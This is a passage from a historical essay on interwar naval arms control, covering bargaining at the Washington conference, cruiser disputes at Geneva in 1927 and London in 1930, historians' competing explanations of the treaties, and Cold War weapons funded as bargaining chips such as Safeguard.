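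The result was also Japan's third option rather than its fourth. If Hughes had used the cable to push Japan as far as it would go, he might have held out for his original terms. Instead he let Japan keep the *Mutsu* and gave it the freeze on bases. He may have judged that the fourth option was too humiliating for Katō to take home, or that freezing the bases was a small enough concession to make anyway.

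Someone who read only the intercepted cables of November could also have underestimated how strongly the Japanese navy felt about the 70 percent ratio. A Japanese naval committee had called that ratio indispensable in July, and the idea was much older, yet Markle infers from the cables that the demand originated with the delegation in Washington.

The codebreaking probably mattered most in early December, when Katō was still telling Hughes that 70 percent was essential. A negotiator who believed him might have offered 65 percent to save the conference. A reasonable estimate of what the codebreakers could have gained on the ratio is therefore 26,250 tons, the difference between 60 and 65 percent under the final ceilings and less than the tonnage of one new battleship. The gain would have been useful, but Katō had decided before Tokyo sent any of these cables that Japan could not let the conference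 fail.

In January the cables may have helped more. Katō and his colleagues repeatedly urged Tokyo to accept the American and British terms, and on the 17th Katō defended the other side's position. Hughes asked for Okinawa six days later. No evidence shows that he did so because of the cables, but if he had read them, he had good reason to think Japan would give way.

### How one exception led to others

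The dispute over the *Mutsu* confirmed that a nearly finished ship is hard to bargain away. But Hughes did stop work on thirteen of the fifteen unfinished American ships and on all the less advanced Japanese ones.

He could not make an exception for just one ship. Allowing Japan a second modern battleship justified allowing the United States two more, which in turn justified two for Britain. Chamberlain told Parliament that the British government had "no alternative" but to build if it was to preserve the agreed ratio. The plan to stop building therefore led to orders for new battleships. The three navies added five new ships totaling about 169,000 tons and scrapped seven old ones totaling about 152,500, so their combined tonnage hardly changed, but their fleets became more powerful.

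The new British ships quickly gained supporters. On 19 December, before the Admiralty had decided what to order, members of Parliament were asking for work at Devonport and Barrow-in-Furness (Hansard (1921)). By the following autumn, trade unionists had joined the shipbuilders in pressing for an early start. *The Engineer*, in the 1922 naval digest, reported that at least £10 million of the £16 million cost would go on wages. The Admiralty planned to save some money by reusing guns and mountings it had ordered for the G3s.

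The exception for the two ships was meant to restore the balance, but American naval officers complained in turn that the ships would give Britain an advantage. Each would carry nine 16-inch guns, one more than a *Colorado*, and Britain would have twenty capital ships to the Americans' eighteen.

Colonel Josiah Wedgwood, a Labour member, asked in the same December debate whether the government had considered buying the *Mutsu* from Japan. The Speaker told him to give notice of the question. The idea made financial sense because Britain's two new ships alone were expected to cost £16 million, so the other powers could have paid Japan generously for the *Mutsu* and still saved money. Japanese pride, however, might have ruled out a sale at any price.

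## France, cruisers and the later naval conferences

France came to Washington with no major capital ship program and failed to get a battle fleet as large as Japan's. It still kept Hughes from limiting cruisers, destroyers and submarines, although it was building almost none of those either. Cruisers then became the main subject of two more conferences. When the Geneva conference met in 1927, the United States had authorized eight new cruisers, and the talks failed. By the London conference of 1930, the United States had authorized twenty-three, and Britain and Japan accepted limits. The larger American program probably improved the terms, but a new British government and months of private talks better explain why the countries reached an agreement at all.

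### A battle fleet France did not mean to build

The French delegates wanted 350,000 tons of capital ships, enough for ten new battleships of the largest permitted size. On 15 December 1921 Hughes offered them 175,000, the same as Italy. Joel Blatt (1994), in Goldstein and Maurer's volume, reports that American experts had first given France the same figure as Japan. The British objected because they wanted a fleet equal to the Japanese and French fleets combined. With France at 175,000 tons, Britain was allowed more than the two combined.

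Hughes wrote to Aristide Briand, the French prime minister, that the success of the conference now depended on France, and that France ought to be rebuilding itself instead of building battleships. Blatt reads this as a veiled financial threat from France's main creditor. Briand gave way two days later, on condition that the limits did not apply to smaller ships.

Maurer thinks France's threat to hold out was empty. A battle fleet as large as Japan's would have been ruinously expensive for a country recovering from the war, and France had no large program under way to make the threat believable. If its delegates had walked out, Britain, Japan and the United States would probably have signed without them. Only a huge and unlikely French building effort could then have upset the ratio. In the earlier example's terms, the other governments could put *p* close to zero.

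Anyone who doubted that France would build the battleships it was claiming would have been right. In its 1920 plan, the French navy saw no urgent need for battleships, because France already had 25 percent more of them than Italy, the naval rival that worried it most. On 26 December 1921 the navy minister, Gabriel Guist'hau, told the national defence council that he would not "spend one centime" on building the 175,000 tons. Briand, who had been defending the claim, said he was sorry not to have known this earlier, since he could have traded battleships for smaller vessels. But giving up ships that nobody expected France to build would not have won it much in return.

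### Why nobody limited the smaller ships

Under Hughes's proportions, France would have had about 150,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 30,000 tons of submarines. It demanded 330,000 tons of cruisers and destroyers and 90,000 tons of submarines, nearly three times its existing submarine tonnage. Paul Doumer, the finance minister, asked whether the navy intended to build so much. The Americans offered to cut their own and Britain's submarine limits to 60,000 tons each and let the other three countries keep the submarine tonnage they had. France refused. Britain, which wanted to abolish submarines, then rejected any limit on the number of ships it would need to fight them.

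France could not quickly build a battle fleet that would endanger Britain. Submarines were much smaller than battleships, and French ports lay close to British trade routes, so Britain had to take even unbuilt French submarines seriously.

France's refusal to accept a cruiser limit also suited the British, who, Buckley says, wanted more cruisers and would probably have blocked a limit themselves if France had not. Balfour had instructions not to restrict cruiser numbers. Refusing a limit is also easier than winning a concession, and although France kept its freedom to build, it did not get any other country to give up a ship.

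Blatt suggests that Britain and the United States might have changed French minds with a joint, open-ended guarantee against Germany. Lloyd George discussed such a trade with Briand that winter but offered too little. France therefore wanted military protection on land in return for limiting submarines, and American battleships could not provide that protection, however many there were.

The treaty did not limit the number of cruisers. The table shows how many each navy had under construction before and after the conference. The 1921 figures come from a naval yearbook and the 1925 figures from the American navy, so small differences between the two years mean little.

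| Under construction | Cruisers, 1921 | Cruisers, 1925 | Destroyers, 1921 | Destroyers, 1925 | Submarines, 1921 | Submarines, 1925 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 8 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 38 | 9 |
| Britain | 6 | 10 | 8 | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| Japan | 6 | 10 | 32 | 22 | 19 | 24 |
| France | 0 | 5 | 1 | 24 | 1 | 23 |
| Italy | 0 | 2 | 14 | 16 | 0 | 10 |

France evidently meant what it said about smaller ships. Its demand at Washington was much larger than its building program, but within four years it was building more destroyers than Japan and almost as many submarines. The Americans had nearly 300 destroyers left from the war and saw no need for more.

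Cruisers caused the most trouble. These fast, long-range ships could scout for a battle fleet and raid or protect trade, and were the most powerful surface warships that anyone could still build in unlimited numbers. Navies soon treated the treaty's upper limits, 10,000 tons and 8-inch guns, as the standard for new cruisers. Ships with 8-inch guns became known as heavy cruisers, and those with 6-inch guns as light cruisers.

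In December 1924 Congress authorized eight heavy cruisers. While the bill was still before the Senate, the British Parliament approved its own cruiser program, so the American plan at first added to the competition. By the start of 1927 Britain had begun or funded twelve of the new cruisers, Japan six, the United States five, France three and Italy two.

### Geneva, 1927

President Calvin Coolidge invited the other four powers to a conference on the smaller ships, but France and Italy declined. Coolidge also asked Congress to delay funding the last three of the eight cruisers because he feared that starting them would alarm the other governments. Supporters of the navy replied that the United States could negotiate successfully only from a position of strength. Congress funded the three ships but did not authorize the ten more that the navy wanted.

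When the conference opened on 20 June, Hugh Gibson, the chief American delegate, read out his government's plan, as Hughes had done. This time the British and Japanese also had plans ready, and they read them out the same day.

The Americans wanted to extend the 5:5:3 ratio to cruisers and proposed 250,000 to 300,000 tons each for themselves and Britain. Britain accepted equality in principle but said it needed 70 cruisers to protect its sea routes. McKercher (1994), in Goldstein and Maurer's volume, puts those 70 cruisers at about 500,000 tons, compared with 50 ships and 400,000 tons for the United States by the end of the talks.

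Britain and the United States also disagreed about the type of cruiser. The American navy had few overseas bases, so it wanted large cruisers with a long range and 8-inch guns. Britain had bases all over the world and preferred a greater number of smaller ships, so it proposed a separate, low limit on heavy cruisers. That would have forced the Americans to use much of their tonnage on light cruisers, which their admirals thought nearly useless. The Japanese wanted low totals and tried to mediate, but the conference broke up on 4 August.

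A larger American program might have helped in one respect. With twenty heavy cruisers under construction, the United States would have been harder to accuse of seeking naval supremacy on the cheap, as Winston Churchill, by then chancellor of the exchequer, did in Cabinet. Instead, it was asking Britain, which had dozens of cruisers in service, to accept a low limit when most of the new American ships were barely begun or only planned.

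But more ships would not have settled the quarrel over types, and heavy American cruisers were what the British wanted to restrict. The Admiralty's planners had also arrived at the figure of 70 cruisers before the conference, by working out what Britain needed to guard its sea routes and blockade an enemy. American building would not reduce that need and could only persuade ministers to overrule the admirals.

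### The cruiser act of 1929

In December 1927 Coolidge asked Congress for a large naval program, and the navy's supporters introduced a bill for 71 ships. The cost caused such an outcry that they cut it to fifteen heavy cruisers and an aircraft carrier. The House passed the smaller bill in March 1928, but the Senate adjourned without voting on it.

That summer Britain and France announced a compromise that would have limited heavy cruisers and left light ones unrestricted. Many Americans concluded that the two governments were conspiring against the US Navy. Coolidge complained in an Armistice Day speech that foreign governments would limit only the ships in which the United States was ahead. On 5 February 1929 the Senate passed the bill by 68 votes to 12.

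Harding had counted on a reaction like this in 1921, but after the failure at Geneva, Congress took eighteen months, and needed a second provocation, to authorize ships much smaller than battleships. A British minister in 1921 could reasonably have doubted that Congress would respond quickly to a breakdown.

Like the 1918 program, the new program Coolidge requested was meant partly as a bargaining chip. Buckley notes that the request allowed for suspending the program if another conference met. Together with the eight ships of 1924, the program gave the United States 23 heavy cruisers built, under construction or authorized.

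### London, 1930

Herbert Hoover became president in March 1929, and Ramsay MacDonald formed a Labour government in Britain in June. As the two governments had arranged in advance, MacDonald suspended work on two cruisers and cancelled two submarines on 24 July, and Hoover announced the same day that he would delay three of the new American cruisers.

MacDonald described the remaining problem to Charles Dawes, the American ambassador: "your main strength is in a program; ours is on the water". The two fleets could become equal only if the United States built ships or Britain scrapped some. The two sides spent the summer bargaining over two numbers.

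| | American heavy cruisers | British cruisers of both types |
|---|---|---|
| Geneva, 1927 | 25 (American position) | 70 |
| British proposal, July 1929 | 18 | 60 |
| Positions in September 1929 | 21 (American), 18 (British) | 50 |
| London treaty, April 1930 | 18 | 50 |

The conference opened on 21 January 1930, and the delegates signed the treaty on 22 April. Only the United States, Britain and Japan accepted these limits:

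| | United States | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy cruisers | 18 (180,000 tons) | 15 (146,800 tons) | 12 (108,400 tons) |
| Light cruisers | 143,500 tons | 192,200 tons | 100,450 tons |
| Destroyers | 150,000 tons | 150,000 tons | 105,500 tons |
| Submarines | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons | 52,700 tons |

The three countries also agreed to dispose of nine more capital ships, and all five powers put off building replacements until after 1936. France and Italy still could not agree on their relative strength and stayed out of the limits on smaller ships. Britain therefore insisted on a clause that let any of the three exceed its limits if shipbuilding by a country outside those limits threatened it.

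### Did the new American cruisers make the difference?

The navy's supporters had said since 1927 that the United States needed ships to bargain with, and the sequence of events fit their argument. Some evidence from London also supports it. Sir Austen Chamberlain, the foreign secretary until June 1929, and his officials warned the Cabinet that only the United States could afford to outbuild Britain, which was still committed to a one-power standard. By March 1929, a month after the cruiser act, Chamberlain had persuaded his colleagues to explore a compromise with Washington over the rules of naval blockade, which he thought lay behind the cruiser dispute.

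The act also gave the Americans something definite to trade. They gave up five of the 23 heavy cruisers and accepted light ones in their place. Britain particularly wanted this because Japan was asking for 70 percent of the American strength, which with 23 American ships would have meant 16 for Japan, one more than Britain planned to have.

Japan's results also fit the argument. Between the Washington conference and early 1927, it built or started 12 cruisers, 35 destroyers and 30 submarines. At London it got 60 percent of the American tonnage in heavy cruisers, but 70 percent in light cruisers and destroyers and equality in submarines. These were better terms than it got for battleships in 1921. Even so, the prime minister, Hamaguchi Osachi, had to overrule his naval staff to accept them.

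However, Britain had begun to economize before the American program existed. In November 1927, three months after the Geneva conference, the Baldwin government announced that it would build only one of the three cruisers planned for that year. Churchill wanted the savings regardless of his views on the Americans. The navy minister said that Britain did not object to an American cruiser fleet as large as its own.

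The change of government explains more. McKercher argues that domestic politics largely determined British policy. MacDonald had spent two years attacking the Conservatives over Geneva, and his supporters expected friendship with the United States and lower spending on arms. McKercher thinks Baldwin and Chamberlain would also have sought a deal but would have bargained harder, because they had to satisfy the navy's defenders in their own party. The cut from 70 cruisers to 50, which did most to close the gap, came within about three months of MacDonald taking office and before the Wall Street crash that October. The Depression therefore cannot have caused the cut, though it gave all three governments another reason to sign.

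Better preparation also helped. At Geneva, naval officers had dominated the American delegation, and the two sides discovered their differences in public. In 1929 politicians first narrowed those differences in private, and MacDonald spent a week in October talking to Hoover. The treaty allowed Britain 339,000 tons of cruisers, the total the British had offered by September.

A bluff also helped the talks. In April 1929 Gibson had said the United States was ready to discuss a "yardstick", a formula for comparing cruisers of different sizes, ages and guns. MacDonald took this seriously and accepted equality on that basis. The Americans had no such formula, and the General Board thought an accurate one was probably impossible. Both sides had quietly dropped the idea by September, but by then they were close to agreement.

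Most likely, British politics and the private talks produced the agreement, and the American program affected its terms, especially the number of heavy cruisers. This judgment is based on timing and motive. The size of the American program, both governments and the method of negotiation all changed between Geneva and London, so comparing the two conferences cannot isolate the effect of each change.

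The cases are more useful as evidence against broad claims about what ships a country needed in order to bargain. France blocked limits on submarines it had not started building, so a country could frustrate an agreement without ships under construction. It could also influence one without finished ships. By 1930 the United States had completed only two of the eight cruisers authorized in 1924, and the fifteen authorized in 1929 were far from ready. Buckley says the American delegates found it hard to negotiate with so few completed ships, yet they secured the right to a cruiser fleet nearly as large as Britain's.

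The cruiser act would have had a fairer test if the government that insisted on 70 cruisers at Geneva had had longer to respond to the prospect of 23 American ones. That government lost the election of May 1929, less than four months after the act passed, and nothing in McKercher's account suggests that it had lowered its figure by then.

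## How historians explain the agreement

Historians have attributed the naval treaty to American leverage, to a shortage of money in the United States, Britain and Japan, and to domestic politics. The shortage of money best explains why the three governments wanted to stop building, while the American building program better explains the ratio they accepted. Without a treaty, they would probably not have entered the full naval race that many people feared, but they would have finished more ships, and each would have had less reason to trust any cuts the others made.

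### The first histories

Harold and Margaret Sprout's *Toward a New Order of Sea Power* (1940) was the first serious history of the conference, according to Ernest May's foreword to Goldstein and Maurer's volume. The Sprouts argued that the conference had prevented an arms race but relied too much on hope. They concluded that governments should take risks for peace but also settle the details and check that others keep their word. These conclusions concern the treaty's effects more than its causes.

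Two later books, Thomas Buckley's *The United States and the Washington Conference* (1970) and Roger Dingman's *Power in the Pacific* (1976), drew on newly opened archives and stressed domestic politics. May observes that political scientists then cited them to warn against arms treaties without lasting public support, at a time when disputes between presidents and Congress were holding up American agreements with the Soviet Union.

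Gerard (1974), in *Weapons Innovations and Arms Control*, compared the Washington conference with the earlier ones at The Hague and with the first American-Soviet talks on strategic weapons. He found no cause common to all arms negotiations, but judged that economics, security and new weapons technology lay behind most of them. That conclusion is safe, but it leaves open how much each factor mattered in 1921, which later writers have disputed.

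### The case for American leverage

On this view, Britain and Japan accepted Hughes's terms because they expected to lose a building race. Maurer argued this most bluntly, writing in a centenary article for The National Interest that the United States, with the world's strongest economy, "held the whip hand". He quotes a British warning that the Americans would outdistance Britain "unless we are prepared to incur overwhelming expenditure".

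Costlow (2022) gives similar evidence from Japan in *Five Arms Control Lessons for the 100th Anniversary of the 1922 Washington Naval Conference*. During the talks, Katō Tomosaburō asked senior naval officials in Tokyo how to respond to the American refusal to move from 60 percent. They replied that they considered 70 percent absolutely mandatory, but the conference had to succeed. They warned that if it broke up over the ratio, a much more intense building competition would follow, and "it is obvious that the Empire cannot compete with the United States numerically". They therefore accepted a lower ratio.

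This reply is stronger evidence than anything Katō said, because he had wanted a compromise from the start and these officials had not. It also shows that they feared the ships the Americans could build in a future race. They did not mention the fifteen already under construction, which fits Costlow's emphasis on shipbuilding capacity.

The leverage argument is weaker for the American side, because Congress would probably not have paid for the whole program. Harding himself was counting on the mood in Congress to change if foreign governments refused an agreement.

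### The case that nobody could go on paying

The American, British and Japanese economies were all in a slump. According to The National Interest, Britain's output fell by 9.7 percent in 1921 and Japan's by more than 8 percent. Japan's naval budget had risen from ¥85 million in 1915 to ¥484 million. Katō said, "I am at my wit's end," and complained that national wealth had not kept pace with naval spending.

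Bruce Berkowitz drew a strong conclusion from such evidence in *Calculated Risks* (1987), a book on arms control. As Maurer (1994) summarizes it, Berkowitz held that domestic politics ruled out heavy spending on battleships, so the three governments would have limited their building even without a treaty. On this view, the treaty "may have been, in reality, irrelevant". Colin Gray, a strategist skeptical of arms control in general, argued similarly in *House of Cards* (1992), using the conference to illustrate the maxim that arms control works only when nobody needs it.

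Berkowitz also compared arms treaties to price controls, which hold down prices for a time without removing the causes of inflation. He argued that the competition continued in weapons the treaty did not cover. This is compatible with his claim that governments were unwilling to spend. A 10,000-ton cruiser cost far less than a capital ship of more than 40,000 tons, so a government unwilling to pay for battleships could still have built cruisers.

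Costlow also argues that arms control usually ratifies decisions governments have already made, which supports Berkowitz. He cites Britain's assumption from 1919 that it would fight no great war for ten years. He also quotes Katō, who reacted to the American invitation by saying there was no chance of building the eight-eight fleet, "so I want to scrap it when given a chance".

Both examples are weaker evidence than they seem. The British Cabinet approved four battlecruisers in July 1921, two years after it adopted the ten-year assumption and in the middle of the slump. Costlow says that financial difficulties forced Katō to scrap his plan, but Katō said he was waiting for a chance to scrap it. He could have asked the Diet to cancel the ships at any time, but he preferred to cancel them in exchange for American cuts.

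The argument from exhaustion fits the United States least well. It had become the world's leading trading nation and a creditor of most of the others. Buckley (1994) thinks it could have afforded to spend at least another $100 million a year on the navy in the 1920s, noting that Americans had spent about $3 billion a year on alcohol before Prohibition. By all but the highest estimates, an extra $100 million a year would have been enough to finish the fifteen ships in six years. Americans chose to pay off debt and cut taxes instead.

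What governments thought they could afford also depended on the economic ideas of the time. In a 2010 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Dingman notes that politicians of the 1920s expected lower government spending to bring back prosperity. By the mid-1930s many believed that higher spending would do so, and the United States began a large naval expansion during a much deeper depression than that of 1921. The earlier slump therefore mattered because ministers responded to it by trying to balance their budgets, and poverty alone cannot explain the restraint of 1921.

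### The case from domestic politics

Dingman argues that leaders sent negotiators to Washington for political advantage at home, though he grants that the war and new doubts about the battleship had made them more willing to consider limits. He finds the political motive clearest in Harding, who had won a record majority but was "widely regarded as a lightweight". Harding's party was still quarrelling over the League of Nations, and Borah had taken the lead on disarmament. Harding wanted to regain the lead, and told his navy secretary that the American plan must be "sufficiently drastic" to convince the country that he was serious about disarmament.

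Arms Control Wonk's *Naval Treaties* (2012) gives a shorter version of the argument and argues that Hughes knew neither the public nor Congress would support a vigorous build-up. Buckley's account is similar, but Maurer thinks Harding hoped to use the proposal to save his building program.

British politics also favoured a deal. The press barons Lord Northcliffe and Lord Rothermere, whose papers usually supported the navy, were attacking government waste. Rothermere wrote of "the folly of the big battleship". Lloyd George offered Rothermere the post of minister for the Admiralty. When Rothermere refused, Lloyd George appointed Lord Lee with orders to cut spending. Maurer (2021), in *David Lloyd George and the American Naval Challenge*, stresses that the prime minister rejected his senior naval advisers' opinion on capital ships.

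The navy got little help from its usual supporters. Britain's Navy League had campaigned for naval supremacy until the end of the war, but Redford, in *Collective security and internal dissent*, finds that its policies had changed radically by the time the conference met. Lloyd George could therefore accept naval equality with the United States with less fear of a public campaign against him than a prime minister would have had before 1914.

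Yet he was not enthusiastic about American naval equality. He had said he would pawn his shirt before he let America dominate the seas, and a speech by Harding on naval power made him feel like ordering as many capital ships as the yards could build. Political pressure to save money restrained him, but he might have given in to demands to protect Britain's naval pride if the Americans had refused to stop building.

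Domestic politics explains the agreement least well in Japan's case. Takahashi wanted money for schools and public works, which favoured an agreement, but the public wanted to keep the *Mutsu* and the newspapers supported a 70 percent ratio. Katō made his concessions despite this pressure.

### Maurer's reply to Berkowitz

Maurer's 1993 essay, reprinted in the 1994 volume, is the fullest answer to the claim that the treaty was irrelevant. He accuses Berkowitz of reading Cold War stalemates back into the 1920s and making the outcome look inevitable.

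Maurer starts with 1919, when Lloyd George in Paris and Grey in Washington both tried and failed to get a naval agreement. If the governments had been bound to agree, he reasons, they should have done so then. This shows that agreement was not automatic, but much had changed by 1921. Britain had accepted naval equality, the economic slump had begun, and Hughes was willing to trade the 1916 program.

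Next he shows that people close to the decision expected a race. In December 1920 Lloyd George told the Committee of Imperial Defence that competing with the United States would be "the biggest decision they had taken since 1914". In January Tyrrell wrote to Colonel House that the arguments of the American big-navy party resembled those of the German admirals before the war. In February Churchill proposed that Britain announce about four capital ships a year for four or five years.

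Churchill's plan would have cost about £37.5 million a year at the price of the G3s, or nearly half of the naval budget then planned for 1922–23. The Treasury was unlikely to allow this for long. Churchill's own views were also unsteady, since in August 1919 he had argued that Britain could stop building major warships altogether. Tyrrell, despite his alarm, suspected that the American program would remain on paper. The letters and minutes prove that the fear of a race was real, which is enough to explain why ministers wanted a treaty, but they don't prove that a race would have happened.

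Maurer then asks why Lloyd George stayed at home. Churchill urged him to attend, and the ambassador in Washington thought that even a short visit might decide the outcome. Frances Stevenson, Lloyd George's secretary and mistress, recorded that he "loathes the idea". Maurer infers that such a shrewd politician would have gone if he had expected a triumph. This is the weakest step in the argument, because Lloyd George was in the middle of the negotiations over Ireland, which were reason enough to stay.

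Most of those preparing for the conference expected any agreement to let the United States finish the 1916 program. Maurer therefore thinks a "managed build-up" by all three countries was a much more likely result than the deep cuts Hughes proposed. He compares it to the American-Soviet agreements of the 1970s, which left both sides free to deploy many new weapons.

Such a build-up could have been large. The Admiralty's naval staff projected that by 1928 Britain would have 13 post-Jutland capital ships, Japan all 16 of its eight-eight program, and the United States 24 modern ships. The American figure must include either older battleships or ships that Congress had not authorized, since the 1916 program had only 16. Under the treaty, Britain ended up with three post-Jutland ships, Japan kept two of its 16, and the United States kept three from the 1916 program.

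Berkowitz could still reply that permission to build ships does not provide the money for them. Congress did not build up to the limits of the actual treaty in the 1920s, and might not have built up to higher ones either. But Britain and Japan would have had to plan for the American ships that such a treaty expressly allowed, and their admirals could have cited it when asking for matching ships.

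Finally, Maurer credits the negotiators with overcoming the disputes that might have ended the talks: the *Mutsu*, the ratio, the bases and the French demands. Katō could have refused the 60 percent ratio, and many of his officers wanted him to.

### Why any agreement, and why this one

Maurer concedes that by the summer of 1921 all three governments wanted relief from the cost of building, and that some form of arms control was the likely outcome. He therefore disagrees with Berkowitz mainly about the terms and about whether a formal treaty was needed to restrain building.

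The agreed ratios reflected what each country expected to happen without a deal. A shortage of money can explain why governments would want some limit, but not why Japan should have 60 percent of the American tonnage instead of 70, or why Britain should accept equality while it still had the larger fleet. Hughes used the unfinished American ships to argue that the United States should count as Britain's equal. Buckley judges that Hughes got a better ratio by not building, while limiting his rivals, than he probably could have got by building.

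Historians also disagree about how much the terms owed to the wider settlement in Asia. Capistrano (2022) writes in *Far Eastern questions* that Japanese historians generally treat the conference's treaties as an interlocking "Washington system". Buckley doubts that such a system existed, because the Americans wanted to solve a few specific problems and refused to commit themselves further. But he thinks the naval treaty depended on the political ones. In the Senate, Lodge scheduled the vote on the Four-Power Treaty first and said it had to be approved before the naval treaty.

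An explanation based only on ships would leave out other concessions, including the end of the Anglo-Japanese alliance and the freeze on Pacific bases.

The choice of ships to give up is less useful for deciding between explanations. In Berkowitz's theory, governments usually agree to scrap old weapons and protect their newest ones. Maurer points out that in 1922 the governments kept many old battleships and abandoned most of the new ones, to the dismay of their admirals. Governments short of money would do this, because they had already paid for the old ships but not the new ones. But rivals also feared the new ships most, so a leverage explanation predicts the same result.

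### If the conference had failed

The three explanations lead to different expectations about what would have followed a breakdown in the talks.

| Explanation | What should have followed a failure | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| American leverage | The Americans keep building, and Britain and Japan come back ready to concede more | Japanese naval officials expected a keener race that Japan could not win |
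| Lack of money | All three governments cancel most of their ships within a few years | Congress had slowed the 1916 program, and Britain's cost-cutting committee had questioned the G3s |
| Domestic politics | The result depends on whom each public blames | After the Geneva conference failed in 1927, Congress took eighteen months to authorize new cruisers |

The failed Geneva Naval Conference of 1927 is the only real test of the three explanations, and it gives some support to each. Britain cut its cruiser program within months of the failure, which fits the argument from lack of money. The United States eventually voted for more ships, partly out of anger at the British, and Britain later accepted a lower limit. The comparison with Washington is limited, however, because cruisers cost much less than capital ships and the slump of 1921 was over.

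A cautious estimate of what the three countries would have built without the treaty lies between a full race and a general halt. Congress would probably have paid for the three unfinished *Colorados*. Japan might well have completed the four ships it had under construction in 1921, and the British Cabinet had approved the four G3s. Counting the newest ships already in service, Japan would then have had six, Britain five and the United States four, compared with two, three and three under the treaty. The total would have been about fifteen instead of eight, without counting any ships that the three countries started in response.

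They might well have started or resumed others. In this estimate the United States has the fewest new ships, and none as large as a G3 or a *Lexington*. Few American presidents could have accepted that comfortably, and the obvious remedy would have been to finish some of the *South Dakotas*. Britain and Japan would then have had to reconsider their own spending cuts.

The best answer to Berkowitz and Gray is that all three governments could have wanted to stop and still have kept building, because stopping was safe only if the others stopped too. Britain's earlier attempt at unilateral restraint had not stopped the 1916 program. A treaty let each government give up its ships knowing that the others would do the same. Gray's maxim fits the 1930s better, when Japan wanted a larger fleet and the treaties could not restrain it.

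Even so, the danger of an arms race was easy to exaggerate. The British naval journalist Hector Bywater wrote that the Anglo-German race before the war had been "a mere bagatelle" next to the programs of 1921. His comparison was accurate for the programs as planned, but much less so for the ships that governments were likely to fund.

### Would Britain have been better off?

Corelli Barnett, in *The Collapse of British Power* (1972), called the conference "one of the major catastrophes of English history". According to Maurer, Barnett argued that Britain should have let the conference fail, built new ships and renewed its alliance with Japan, which would have balanced American power and protected the Empire in the Pacific.

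Barnett's argument about the ships has some merit. Britain entered the Second World War with an old battle fleet, and the admirals' warnings about the loss of skilled workers and armour plants were reasonable. Twelve new capital ships would have been useful in 1939, even if they had needed modernizing by then.

But twelve ships at the price of the G3s would have cost about £113 million, and the United States could still have built more. Renewing the alliance would also have given Congress a reason to pay for the American ships, and risked quarrels with Canada and with Washington over the war debt.

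Barnett's plan also relied on Japan's friendship. Without it, Britain would have needed a fleet in the Pacific. Admiral John Jellicoe, who toured the Empire in 1919 to assess its naval needs, recommended sixteen capital ships there at a running cost of £14 million a year. That was almost a quarter of the £60 million limit the Cabinet had just set for the whole navy. An alliance signed in 1921 might not have survived Japan's attempt in the 1930s to dominate China, where Britain had large interests.

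Maurer thinks Britain and the United States were unlikely to fight each other in any event. If so, Britain had little need to match the American navy, and the heavy spending Barnett favored would have risked American goodwill when Britain would later need American help more than any other country's.

### Threatening a rival that is short of money

A threat to outbuild a rival works best when the rival is short of money, so leverage and exhaustion are compatible explanations, though they are often presented as competing ones. In the earlier example, country B's loss was whatever remained after its best response to country A's squadron. Suppose that response is to build ships of its own, which leaves B with a loss of 30 when its finances are sound. In a slump, the same ships require painful cuts elsewhere, so the loss is 45. If B thinks A has a 0.6 chance of finishing the squadron, it will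 concede up to 18 in good times and up to 27 in a slump.

A shortage of money in A has the opposite effect. If the slump also makes A's legislature reluctant to pay, B may lower its estimate from 0.6 to 0.3. It will then concede at most 13.5, less than it would have when both countries were prosperous.

If a country is so poor that it would cancel its ships whatever its rival did, its promise not to build is worth nothing, and the rival should not make concessions for it. Berkowitz's argument implies that Britain and Japan were both in this position. Britain's orders for the G3 battlecruisers suggest that it was not, and neither was Japan with respect to the ships it was already building.

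Historians who attribute the agreement to exhaustion need to specify whose, because Britain's debts and Japan's slump strengthened Hughes's bargaining position, while the reluctance of Congress weakened it.

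## Cold War weapons built or funded as bargaining chips

From 1969, American officials openly asked Congress to fund nuclear weapons partly so that negotiators could trade them away. The results were mixed. The United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defenses after Congress funded an American system, although the Soviets may have wanted those limits anyway. Missiles with multiple warheads, which the Defense Department also defended as bargaining chips, stayed in service, and the Soviets built their own. The strongest example of the tactic working is the missiles that NATO deployed in Europe from 1983, because the Soviet Union later agreed to destroy about two missiles for every American one.

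Wilson's 1918 program and the cruiser act of 1929 had rested partly on the bargaining-chip argument. It became routine after the United States and the Soviet Union opened the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in November 1969. The talks went on for years, so officials could say of almost any weapon that this was the wrong time to cancel it. Hayes (1974), in *Equality + Bargaining Chips = Arms Race*, quotes Secretary of Defense James Schlesinger calling specific weapons programs "the coin of this particular realm". President Richard Nixon and Henry Kissinger, his chief foreign policy adviser, similarly defended keeping American troops in Europe, arguing that a unilateral withdrawal would leave the Soviet bloc with no reason to negotiate.

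### Safeguard and the ABM Treaty

An anti-ballistic missile (ABM) system fires interceptors at incoming warheads. A government with an effective system might hope to strike first and survive retaliation, and its rival would probably build more missiles to overwhelm the defenses. In 1967 President Lyndon Johnson proposed that both powers give up such defenses and stop adding missiles. The Soviets refused. They led in missile defense but were still catching up in missiles, so, as Cooper points out, a freeze would have locked in their disadvantage.

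Johnson's administration then planned a light defense of American cities. In March 1969 Nixon's administration replaced it with Safeguard, a plan for twelve sites, the first two of which would protect missile bases. *America's Cold Warrior*, a biography of the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, says Safeguard's primary purpose was leverage in SALT. Nitze also wanted the defense for its own sake, and he lobbied Congress to fund it.

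In August 1969 the Senate split 50–50 on an amendment to deny Safeguard funding, and Vice President Spiro Agnew voted against it. According to *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018), the vote changed the position of Melvin Laird, the secretary of defense, and his deputy, David Packard, who had wanted all twelve sites. By the autumn they no longer expected Congress to pay for them, so they began to favour a treaty that would limit the Soviets to two sites, the number Congress had approved. In April 1970 the Americans proposed a limit of one or two sites each, and the Soviets immediately accepted the idea in principle.

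That summer, opponents in the Senate tried again to cut off Safeguard's funding. The administration replied that it needed the system as a bargaining chip, and it won. The debate also suggested that Congress might pay for more sites if they protected missile fields, and Laird and Packard regretted the April offer. In 1971 the Defense Department demanded four American sites for each Soviet one, and the negotiators later fell back to two for one. The Soviets held out for equality until Nixon gave way. The ABM Treaty of May 1972 allowed each country two sites, with up to 100 interceptors at each. A 1974 protocol reduced this to one site per country. The Americans finished only one site, in North Dakota, and soon closed it because it was not worth the cost.

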